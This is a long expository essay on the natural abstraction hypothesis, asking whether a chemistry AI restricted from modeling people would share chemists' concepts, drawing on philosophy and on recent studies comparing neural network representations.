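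Two learners' concepts can also match more loosely, as in a random walk, where a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One learner summarizes the walk by recording the point's position at the middle moment, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another does the same but divides the walk at slightly different moments. Both record positions at every scale, but they hardly ever record the same one. Still, a position in the middle of one learner's record is fairly predictable from a few neighboring positions at a somewhat finer scale in the other's. If chemistry is like this, a chemist would need several of her own terms to translate each of the system's concepts.

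## Thought experiments about different observers

The translation theorem covers learners who watch the same variables and predict them equally well. A machine and a chemist may watch different variables, predict them with different accuracy, and want different things from the data. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post, argues that such differences change a learner's concepts. It attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the learners, and hardly at all to the world.

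The fellow looks for two learners whose different concepts would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose one learner sees through a color camera and another through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera, and only the first forms the concept "blue." A defender of the hypothesis would attribute the difference to the camera. An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid outsiders, has no concept of a laptop because he has never come across one. A tarantula would not form a good concept of Bulgaria even if it were exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history, because its nervous system is too small. Mice recognize the vibrations of a cat approaching from behind, and honeybees recognize the dance with which another bee reports flowers 40 meters away, but humans have no use for either concept. Humans can learn what the dance means, but it took years of study by people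 who particularly wanted to know.

Each excuse is reasonable on its own, but accepting all of them means expecting agreement only between learners with similar senses, surroundings, resources and goals. The fellow calls the end point of adding such excuses the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, which is that identical learners will use the same concepts.

### The pixel game

Bees differ from people in their eyes, brains and goals all at once, so the fellow designed a game in which only one thing changes at a time. The board has 6 by 6 pixels, each starting as black or white at random. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half, so a perfect score is 36.

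A program can play perfectly with 72 rules, one for each combination of pixel and color. It can also play perfectly with four rules if it treats 18 of the pixels as "top half" and the other 18 as "bottom half." Unlike the 72-rule program, this one contains a concept. A training process that penalizes long programs would tend to find the short one, while a process without the penalty could stop at the long one.

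The fellow then changes only the goal. A new player has the same view of the board and the same pressure toward short programs, but it scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. Its short program will use "rim" and "inner square" and has no need for halves. Knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it lies on the rim, because each half contains 10 rim pixels and 8 inner ones. A board that is perfect for the halves player earns the rim player 18 points, the same as a random board earns on average.

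However, the hypothesis is about information shared between parts of a system, which the game leaves out. The pixels start out independent, so no part of the board carries information about any other, and the only natural latent is a constant. A commenter on the post similarly argued that if nature is just the board, "top half" isn't in nature, because it comes from the scoring.

A board with some structure would give a different result. Suppose the top and bottom halves each start in a single color, chosen by separate coin tosses, and a player sees only the pixel under its cursor. The rim player would now have a good reason to learn about the halves, because looking at one pixel in each reveals the other 34. It would learn "rim" and "inner square" from the scoring and "top half" and "bottom half" from the board.

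The same commenter proposed putting both players on one board. The halves player would then have to learn "rim" and "inner square" to predict which pixels its rival will flip back, because the rival's goals have become part of its environment. A learner can pick up concepts that come from someone else's goals, but it does so by modeling that person, which is what developers of a restricted system are trying to prevent. Without a model of people, the system can share with them only the concepts that don't depend on human goals.

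### What would refute the hypothesis

Another commenter, apparently Wentworth, answered the fellow's four conditions separately. The commenter wrote that learners need mostly the same surroundings but don't need similar senses, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before their concepts agree. For example, people can't see ultraviolet light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Learners also don't need similar resources or goals, and the commenter wrote that finding learners who failed to converge under different pressures and goals would be one of the most standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. The commenter added that the pressures and goals must reward fairly general-purpose abilities and that the learner must actually acquire them.

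The argument for this is based on how much computation reasoning takes. A learner can reason about atoms one by one, which is correct but takes a lot of computation, or use a summary that doesn't match the world, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. According to the commenter, reasoning that is correct and takes little computation has to go through natural abstractions. The savings can be enormous. An aspirin molecule has 94 electrons, and writing down an arbitrary quantum state of their spins alone takes 2⁹⁴ numbers, or about 2 × 10²⁸.

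In Martín Soto's *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), which records a conversation between the two, Wentworth explains why generality matters. He imagines a game whose players find out how to win only late in the game. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information and to build tools that would help under any rules. Such a player tracks many natural abstractions, because any of them might turn out to matter, and learns to pick up new ones.

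One reader of the fellow's post brought up Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and learned language through touch. Her case shows that a person can acquire ordinary concepts through unusual senses. But her teacher already had those concepts, so the case is weaker evidence that a learner with unusual senses would arrive at them alone.

The generality condition could also make the hypothesis unfalsifiable. Whenever a learner has strange concepts, a defender can reply that it wasn't general enough. To avoid this, researchers have to measure generality independently of the learner's concepts, for instance by its performance on tasks outside its training.

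The commenter made a prediction that also covers narrow learners. If natural abstractions form a discrete set, researchers should not find learners whose concepts form a continuum. In the pixel game they would, because the scoring could reward any of 2³⁶ patterns (about 69 billion), and changing one pixel at a time leads from "top half" to "inner square". A defender can again answer that these concepts come from the scoring. A fair test would train many learners on different goals in a structured world, then check whether their concepts cluster or spread out evenly.

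### Learners that are narrow by design

By design, the chemistry system does not meet the generality condition. The hypothesis still predicts that it will use some subset of the natural abstractions in chemistry. Chemists also use a subset, but not necessarily the same one. If chemistry had 1,000 natural abstractions, and the chemists and the system each used 300 of them, chosen independently, they would share about 90.

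The overlap may matter less than it seems, because the chemists are general learners and should be able to pick up the concepts they lack. Wentworth told Soto that even if an AI system developed a goal about tiny molecular patterns, he expected to understand the concept once he paid attention to it. People did come to understand the bee's dance, which supports his view, but it took years of work, and learning other unfamiliar concepts may too.

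Narrowness does more to weaken the argument that observers need natural abstractions to save computation, because it makes both alternatives easier. Reasoning that would otherwise take too much computation becomes feasible when the subject is small. For example, chess programmers have computed the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backward from the end of the game, and a program that looks up these tables plays such positions perfectly with no concept of strategy. Training also doesn't correct inaccurate summaries that happen to fit the narrow range of the training data.

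Developers can instead make the system more general about molecules without giving it information about people. They can penalize large networks and train the system on many chemical tasks without deciding in advance which one it will have to do, as in Wentworth's game. Nobody knows how much generality would be enough.

### Agreement that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which draws a comparison to sharks and dolphins, centers on these dependencies. The strongest shared pressure is to save the energy that computation uses, so every learner benefits from compressing what it knows. Someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, doesn't need to learn it separately for sheep and coins.

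The post predicts that aliens living under our physics would probably discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they were also about our size, they would have concepts for liquids, containers and tools. They would share our concepts of "chair," "money" and "promise" only if they studied Earth.

Chemistry is hard to place on this scale. Molecules behave the same way everywhere, which suggests that chemical concepts belong with arithmetic. But "strong acid" usually means an acid that gives up nearly all its available hydrogen ions in water, and chemists use water because it is abundant on Earth. The acid in vinegar is weak in water but strong in liquid ammonia. Chemists from a world with liquid ammonia instead of water would recognize acidity but draw the line between weak and strong acids somewhere else.

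Under both hypotheses, similar learners should agree, so evidence that they do can't decide between natural and convergent abstractions. Learners that differ a lot are more informative, and a restricted system is one of the few kinds of such learners that developers can build. The two hypotheses also differ on how far anyone can rely on a shared concept. If the agreement depends on circumstances, it may hold for ordinary cases and fail when someone searches hard for exceptions, as people do when they alter images to fool a network.

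Readers of the post doubted that the two hypotheses are different. One argued that almost every learner faces the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if agreement required more than that. But learners under the same pressures may still arrive at different solutions. Squid and sharks both need to swim fast, for example, but they swim in different ways. The disagreement is over whether there is one accurate and efficient way to describe the world or several, with the learner's design determining which one it uses.

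Another reader expected the answer to depend on the subject. Systems that learn a small, fixed world such as chess would share many concepts, while the concepts learned from a game that players can build up in many ways would depend more on accidents of learning. If that is right, a narrow subject helps a restricted system, as long as the subject isn't so small that the system doesn't need concepts.

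### Which concepts are likely to be shared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that an advanced AI system would think in concepts completely alien to people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that their disagreement on this point explains most of the difference between their forecasts. He writes that if he stopped believing in natural abstractions, he would find a 99 percent chance of disaster reasonable. He thinks there is roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right about alien concepts.

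Yudkowsky's answer was less sweeping than Wentworth had guessed. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, because electrons belong to the purely predictive part of describing nature. He expects AI and human concepts to match less well when they are about what one can do with things, and much less well when they depend on the thinker's own workings. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand," since ease isn't a property of the environment and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to human effort.

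This is encouraging for a restricted system learning chemistry, which consists largely of predictive facts. Its output is more of a problem, because a recipe is a set of actions, and whether a compound is "easy to make" depends on who is making it and with what equipment. To write a readable explanation, the system would also benefit from the concept Yudkowsky thinks it is most likely to lack.

Wentworth returned to the example a year and a half later, in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He found it obvious that a machine wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way a person does. He tentatively thought that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any system that predicts people. A system restricted from modeling people can't learn the concept this way, because it would be part of a human model.

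A reader in the same discussion challenged the predictive concepts too. Human concepts have some error, and a powerful system will aim for much less. The reader suspects that any description of the world that accurate is very different from ours, either simple in an unfamiliar way or very complicated. Something similar happened in chemistry, where Robert Mulliken, who helped to develop molecular orbital theory, remarked in 1965 that familiar concepts tended to disappear as calculations became more accurate. Chemists kept the concepts anyway, because a precise energy for one molecule doesn't suggest which molecule to try next. The reader's worry is most serious where the system predicts better than people can, which is where they most want its outputs.

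### Green, grue and natural kinds

If a concept is a cluster of similar things, the concept depends on how a learner measures similarity. One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gave color as an example. A computer can code a color by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and lightness. Two reds that look the same may be neighbors in the red-green-blue code but have hues of 1 and 359 degrees, at opposite ends of the hue scale. Another reader answered that information theory avoids the problem, because recoding a variable without loss doesn't change how much information it carries about other variables.

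Philosophers have argued over a deeper version of the problem for decades. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined the word "grue." With 2030 as the cutoff, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." But the two claims imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2031.

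Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a person starts with, so the date in "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen," which swaps the two colors, would need a date to define "green," as what is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that people are right to prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in predictions. That record belongs to a community of speakers, and a restricted system has no access to it.

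The translation theorem doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because it assumes that learners assign the same probabilities to what they will see. A learner who expects green emeralds in 2031 assigns different probabilities from one who expects blue emeralds. If a learner shares our expectations and merely prefers the words "grue" and "bleen," the theorem applies and the translation is perfect. The learner's reports would still be tedious to read, since it would call the green emeralds of 2031 bleen.

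A stronger argument is that "grue" requires more measurement. A camera gives the same reading for a green stone on any date, so a learner that uses "grue" also needs a clock. But real data can contain something like Goodman's cutoff date. If a laboratory replaced its spectrometer in March, a network that receives the date along with the readings might learn a concept that means one thing before March and another afterward.

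In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine argued that our sense of similarity works as well as it does because animals that grouped things badly tended to die before they could reproduce. This supports the idea that the world shapes concepts, but only as far as survival requires. Color helps an animal find food but matters little in physics. Quine thought that science gradually replaces inherited similarity with something better, and chemistry was one of his examples. Chemists can say that two molecules match if they contain the same elements connected in the same way, regardless of how the substances look. Their concepts therefore depend less on human senses and more on the substances themselves, which makes it more likely that a machine without those senses would share them.

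Quine also worried about whole theories that make all the same predictions. In a 1975 paper, *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*, he imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics text. The result contradicts the original but predicts the same observations, and swapping the words back removes the conflict. He thought it plausible that some rival theories can't be reconciled by redefining words. The theorem about natural latents rules this out for natural latents over the same observables, because any two of them determine each other.

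Richard Boyd, writing mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, offered a middle position. He described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism holds together. Stripes, size and teeth go together in tigers because tigers share ancestors and breed with one another, though no single trait makes an animal a tiger. In the discussion of Soto's conversation, a commenter similarly described the shared genome of a tree species as a natural latent. An observer can learn it from a moderate sample of the trees, and after that, examining one tree adds little to what they know about another. Long before anyone could read DNA, people could tell that something like this genome existed.

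Boyd and Wentworth both appeal to the success of science. Wentworth argues in his slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that short summaries of the relevant information must exist fairly often for science to work as it does. But Boyd's kinds have vague edges, since the mechanisms behind them are imperfect. Oak species, for example, often interbreed. He also held that a kind is natural relative to the questions a discipline asks. Boyd's view fits poorly with a sharply discrete set of abstractions that holds for every learner, but quite well with a set that chemists and a chemistry system could share because they work on the same questions.

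### Who chooses the summary of a gas

The gas in a sealed box is the hypothesis's standard example, so it matters whether temperature and pressure come from the gas or from the observer. Physicists call the step from exact molecular positions to such a summary coarse-graining. The case for the observer starts with entropy, which Ludwig Boltzmann related to the number *W* of detailed arrangements that fit a given summary:

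*S* = *k* ln *W*,

where *k* is a constant. To count the arrangements, a physicist has to divide a continuous range of positions and speeds into cells, and nothing in classical physics dictates the size of the cells. This choice turns out to be mostly harmless. Smaller cells multiply every count by the same factor, which adds the same amount to every entropy and leaves the differences between entropies unchanged.

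The choice of which properties to include matters more. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart, one on each side of a partition in a box. If someone removes the partition, a physicist of that time sees nothing happen and reports no change in entropy. Later, someone discovers a material that lets only one kind through, and an engineer can use it to make the mixing push a piston. One mole of gas at 300 kelvin, half of each kind, yields up to about 1,700 joules. The physicist and the engineer are both right about what they can do. The observer's equipment determines which properties belong in the summary, but once those are chosen, the gas determines what follows from them.

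Soto raised a similar objection to Wentworth, that pressure seems useless to someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be. Wentworth replied that such a person still can't predict the position better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, except for the very near future. In air, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's path by roughly a hundred. If someone knew the position to within 10⁻²⁰ of the molecule's width, the error would grow to the full width after about ten collisions, or a couple of billionths of a second.

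Soto pointed out that this argument depends on how precisely the observer can measure. An observer with different senses could distinguish different states of the gas and might need a different summary, so natural abstractions depend on the observer. Wentworth agreed, but he expects capable learners to extend their original senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras, and to end up with similar abstractions.

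This suggests a precaution that doesn't require modeling people. The chemistry system's developers can train it on readings from the instruments that the chemists own. If its data came from a detector that separates the two kinds of argon, and the chemists had no such detector, its concepts could depend on a difference they can't observe.

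## Comparisons between neural networks

The theorems and thought experiments describe what learners would share under stated conditions. Researchers can check what trained neural networks share because they can record every number a network computes. Most of the networks compared so far process text or photographs, and the results depend considerably on how researchers measure similarity.

### Scoring the likeness of two networks

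Two networks usually encode an input as lists of numbers with different lengths, and the fifth number in one list has no connection to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and check whether they treat the same ones as similar. If they do, and one network gives an oak and a pine similar lists, the other should too.

Mutual nearest neighbors is a score for this. For each input *i*, take the *k* inputs whose lists are closest to its own in network A, do the same in network B, and count how many appear in both groups. The score is the average over all *n* inputs:

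score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Suppose two small networks each encode a picture as a single number, and *k* is 2.

| Picture | Number in A | Number in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0 | 9 | pine, cat | pine, truck | 1 |
| Pine | 1 | 10.5 | oak, cat | oak, truck | 1 |
| Cat | 5 | 1 | dog, pine | dog, truck | 1 |
| Dog | 6 | 0 | cat, pine | cat, truck | 1 |
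| Truck | 12 | 4 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |

The networks share six of ten neighbors, so the score is 0.6. But with only five pictures, a network that picked neighbors at random would score *k*/(*n* − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global score. For each network, it starts from a table with one entry for every pair of inputs, which is the inner product of their two lists (multiply the lists number by number and add up the results). The entry is large when the lists point in similar directions. After centering, which subtracts the average list, the score compares the tables *K* and *L*:

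CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and near 0 if large entries in one table don't correspond to large entries in the other. For the five pictures, it is 0.37. CKA depends on the distance between the truck and the pine, but that distance affects the neighbor score only if it changes which pictures are neighbors.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

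Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) stated the best-known version of the convergence claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as networks become more capable, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, and that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with photographs and sentences as the shadows.

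Huh and colleagues used the neighbor score, with *k* = 10, to compare 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each network on 19 image classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the network did at least 80 percent as well as the best of the 78. Networks that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than networks that solved few.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language networks, giving the vision networks 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language networks the captions. Language networks that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks. But the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other. Chance would give about 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. They leave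 open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a large difference that still needs explaining.

They suggest three causes of convergence, all of which affect what to expect from a restricted system.

- **Many tasks.** Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so networks that must do more have fewer options.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to come close to it, whatever its design.
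- **Simplicity.** Training favors simple solutions, and may do so more strongly in larger networks, which would keep them from using their extra room to diverge.

The chemistry system could be large, and training would favor simple solutions there too. But it works on a single subject, so the pressure from many tasks is weaker. Huh and colleagues say their argument holds only for systems that must do well on many tasks, and that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts detached from reality.

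They also show mathematically how a photograph network and a text network could converge. Take a network that learns to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. Under mild conditions, the best solution gives them lists *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) whose inner product is

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + a constant,

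where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. If snow and mittens turn up together eight times as often as chance predicts, the ratio is 8. Now suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that no two events share either. The ratios are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both networks arrive at the same table of inner products.

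Real pictures and sentences don't correspond this neatly. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech," and captions leave out visual detail. Huh and colleagues expect networks to agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. To test this, they shortened detailed captions and found that language networks agreed less with vision networks on the shorter ones. They also estimated how similar colors are from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared the results with language networks trained only on text. Both gave roughly the same layout of colors, which also resembled the layout that people perceive.

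### Agreement by chance

A high similarity score means little without knowing what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level rises with the size of the networks, so larger networks can appear to converge when they don't.

Part of the problem is width, the length of a network's lists. If two unrelated networks produce random lists with more numbers than there are inputs, almost every input can have its own direction in each network. Each input then has a large inner product with itself and a small one with every other input, so the two tables look alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of the width *d* to the number of inputs *n*. For random lists of equal width, it is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, lists of 256 numbers would score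 about 0.2, and lists of 4,096 numbers about 0.8. The lists in real networks vary mainly along a limited number of directions, which lowers these scores. The neighbor score has a chance level of only *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width.

Networks with more layers can also get higher similarity scores by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 scores, while comparing a 40-layer network with an 80-layer one gives 3,200, and the highest of 3,200 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288. In simulations with random numbers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, although the simulated networks had nothing in common.

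Their correction is to shuffle the inputs. They pair each image with the caption of some other image, so that a photograph of a beetle may go with a caption about a lighthouse. The networks keep their width and depth, but any real relation between the pairs is gone. They compute the score again, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this with many different shuffles. The threshold is the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is zero below the threshold, and above it is

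(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layers, because correcting every layer pair separately and then picking the highest score would bring back some of the inflation.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language network, again with 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each score, they calculated how closely it followed the ranking of the language networks by ability, which is different from how alike the networks are. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Ability therefore accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in linear CKA after the correction,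 compared with 74 percent before.

They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbors, but not about how the inputs are arranged overall. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no agreement after the correction, so the networks didn't agree on distances even within a neighborhood. The results were similar for networks that process video, although small video networks agreed little with any language network.

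The correction does limited damage to the 2024 study, because Huh and colleagues based their main results on neighbors and had found only a very weak trend with CKA. But a single shared model of reality should also determine how far apart things are, and the evidence that networks agree on those distances is now weak.

### Neighbors and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes the conclusion that agreement is purely local. The neighbor score uses only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all inputs and takes into account how similar each pair is. Either difference might explain why CKA's trend weakened.

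To separate the two, You and colleagues built a score that covers all the inputs but still ignores distances. If the 1,024 inputs are towns, 1,023 roads can connect them all with the shortest possible total length. They find these roads in each network and count the ones both networks share. With the same 204 pairs and shuffling correction, every pair shared more roads than chance predicts, and agreement generally rose with capability. This score ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbor score did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

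That correlation is less surprising because the shortest road network always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of the roads. The network score therefore repeats much of what the neighbor score measures. The longer roads between clusters of towns are better evidence of agreement on the overall arrangement, but the combined score doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from them. You and colleagues acknowledge that road networks capture only one kind of overall structure.

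Their test of distances is more informative. They gave each shared road partial credit according to how similar its lengths *a* and *b* were in the two networks, after adjusting for the networks' different scales:

credit = exp(−|log(*a*/*b*)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the road keeps 91 percent of its credit at τ = 1, 39 percent at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, scores for shared roads kept on average 83, 35 and 5.5 percent of their value, and scores for shared neighbors, credited the same way, kept 86, 39 and 6 percent. The trend with capability also flattened as the test became stricter.

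These losses are roughly what one would expect if the lengths typically differed by 10 to 20 percent. A difference of that size might be acceptable to a chemist who only wants to know which compounds resemble each other. But most distances between long lists of numbers are nearly equal, so a 10 percent difference can separate a close neighbor from an unrelated input.

Both studies support the idea that networks agree on which things are alike, and this is the kind of agreement a chemist could use most easily. But if her grouping of compounds matched the system's only as well as the best vision and language networks matched each other, she would have chosen only one or two of the ten compounds the system places nearest to a given one.

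### Networks that have learned nothing

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones gives a less favorable picture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language networks on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained networks and 0.864 between untrained networks, which still had their random initial weights. The neighbor score with *k* = 5 was also lower for trained networks, at 0.435 compared with 0.592 for untrained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the networks' common design, and that training makes them less similar.

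This seems to contradict the finding that capable networks are more alike. The objection about width applies to the CKA figures, because Usama and Chang used no shuffling correction and all of these networks have lists of more than 800 numbers. But chance can't explain the neighbor score, because its chance level is only 5/799, or about 0.006.

A likely explanation is that both networks received the same text. An untrained network scrambles its input, but similar inputs usually stay similar, so two problems with nearly the same wording will get similar lists in any untrained network. This can't happen between a vision network and a language network, because the pixels of a photograph and the letters of its caption have nothing in common until the networks have learned what they depict. Shuffling wouldn't reveal the effect of shared text, because it breaks the match between the inputs and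 so removes the similarity that comes from the text as well as any that comes from learning.

The studies also make different comparisons. Huh and colleagues compare weaker trained networks with stronger ones, while Usama and Chang compare trained networks with untrained ones. Networks could therefore move apart early in training and grow more alike as they become more capable.

| Study | Networks compared | Correction for chance | Main result |
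|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Vision with vision, vision with language | None | Shared neighbors increase with capability, up to 0.16 between vision and language |
| Gröger and colleagues | Vision or video with language | Shuffled pairs | The trend holds for neighbors and weakens for CKA |
| You and colleagues | Vision or video with language | Shuffled pairs | The trend also holds for road networks, but not for exact distances |
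| Usama and Chang | Language with language | None, but an untrained baseline | Untrained networks are more alike than trained ones |

A comparison of two chemistry networks trained on the same spectra would need the untrained baseline as well as the shuffled one. Otherwise the score might reflect only similarities among the input spectra.

Usama and Chang also found that networks were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). The neighbor score showed the same pattern. This fits poorly with the idea that networks converge because they model reality correctly. Both CKA figures are higher than the 0.612 for the full set, perhaps partly because each group contains only about 200 problems, which raises the CKA expected by chance.

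Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that networks that succeed at arithmetic have to work in similar ways because it allows few correct methods, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. If it is right, a restricted system is more likely to share concepts with other learners in a subject where few methods work.

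The similarity also depended on which part of the network they compared. They divided each network at the first layer where they could predict from its internal numbers whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The networks seem to process a question similarly but produce their answers differently. This is discouraging for the chemists, since the reasons for choosing a compound may lie in the later part of the network.

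### Joining and translating networks

Similarity scores don't show whether one network could use another's representation. Researchers test this by stitching, in which they train a small connector between the early layers of one network and the late layers of another and see how well the combination performs. Huh and colleagues describe several such experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected a vision network to a language network with a single linear map, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. The connector has to be simple for the result to mean much, because a large one could learn the task by itself.

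Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tried stitching on networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment, for example when a robot pushes a block or moves a rope. Each network combined an existing vision network, which the researchers left unchanged, with a predictor that they trained. They used several vision networks but gave every predictor the same design.

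Li and colleagues chose one well-performing predictor as a reference and compared the others with it during training. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than the vision networks that supplied their inputs. Agreement often rose with further training, although the predictors didn't generally become more like their own vision networks. This suggests that the agreement came from learning to predict the same environment. They could also join parts of several pairs of predictors with small connectors, and the combinations still planned actions with limited loss of performance.

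The predictor that received its input from ResNet, an older type of vision network, didn't converge toward the reference. Li and colleagues attribute this to the design of ResNet. But that predictor also gave the worst results in four of the five environments, so weak performance may be part of the reason. A chemistry system that learns from measurements would resemble these predictors more than it would resemble a language network. The comparison still favors convergence, since the predictors had the same design, goal and environment.

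Translation without matching examples is a harder test than stitching. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vec2vec to convert one model's lists into another's without giving it the same passage in both forms. It maps the lists from both models into a common space and translates from there.

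In one test, they translated lists into the form used by a model called GTR, then searched 8,192 candidates for the correct passage. The correct passage ranked first 99 percent of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. Untranslated lists gave an average rank of about 4,169, no better than guessing. A standard method for matching two collections gave an average rank of about 2,774 and almost never ranked the correct passage first.

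Translation without matching examples is possible for the same reason that someone could match two unlabeled maps of the same towns if one had been rotated. The distances between the towns identify them, as long as the pattern is irregular enough that the maps fit together in only one way. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear transformations for the alignment, so the text models must arrange passages very similarly. But these models all process text, and Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on the same kind of text they had trained it on.

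This suggests a way to match a system's concepts to words without giving the system any information about people. Developers could train a separate network on the chemical literature and then translate the restricted system's lists into that network's lists. Only the dictionary would contain a human model, and it wouldn't choose any recipes, although its translations could mislead chemists. It is unclear whether lists from spectra and lists from articles are similar enough for this. The low scores between vision and language networks suggest that this translation would be much harder than translating between two text models.

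### Individual features

Even a perfect score on mutual nearest neighbors or CKA wouldn't show that two networks have the same individual concepts, because rotating a representation changes neither score. For example, one network might store a gear's speed *s* and temperature *t* on comparable scales, while another stores (*s* + *t*)/√2 and (*s* − *t*)/√2. The distance between any two gears is the same in both networks, so both scores are 1, but no single number in the second network gives the speed. The scores therefore can't support the claim that natural abstractions are discrete.

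Researchers have to look for particular features instead. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues (2023), who found individual neurons, which they called Rosetta neurons, that respond to the same visual patterns in several vision networks. So at least some of the numbers in these networks aren't arbitrary blends. For language networks, Usama and Chang cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear transformations to carry representations of concepts from one network to another and influence the second network's behavior. This is evidence of shared directions in the space of lists, even where no single number stands for the concept.

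Usama and Chang tested a single feature, whether a network was about to answer correctly. They trained a simple classifier to read this from one network's internal numbers, then applied it to another network. The classifier was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when they shuffled the labels. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the gain is small.

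They then removed the part of the representation that held this information and checked whether the networks' answers changed. Only 1.5 percent of the answers changed in this test, which relied on the five problems that all 14 networks had solved. With a larger set of 224 problems that at least ten networks had solved, 5.5 percent changed. The networks share some information about whether they are right, but they seem to hardly use it.

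A chemistry system might represent acidity exactly as chemists do but choose its catalysts on some other basis. Explaining its choices by acidity would then be wrong. To rule this out, the developers would have to change the network's internal value for acidity and see whether its choice of catalysts changes.

### Data that people made

The main limit on this evidence is that most of these networks learned from things people wrote, labeled or photographed, so they may agree because they had the same human sources. People photograph what interests them, usually from eye level with the subject near the middle, and write about what they find worth mentioning. For example, English speakers often write "black sheep", though most sheep are white. A network that learns which words and objects go together learns these habits along with facts about the world.

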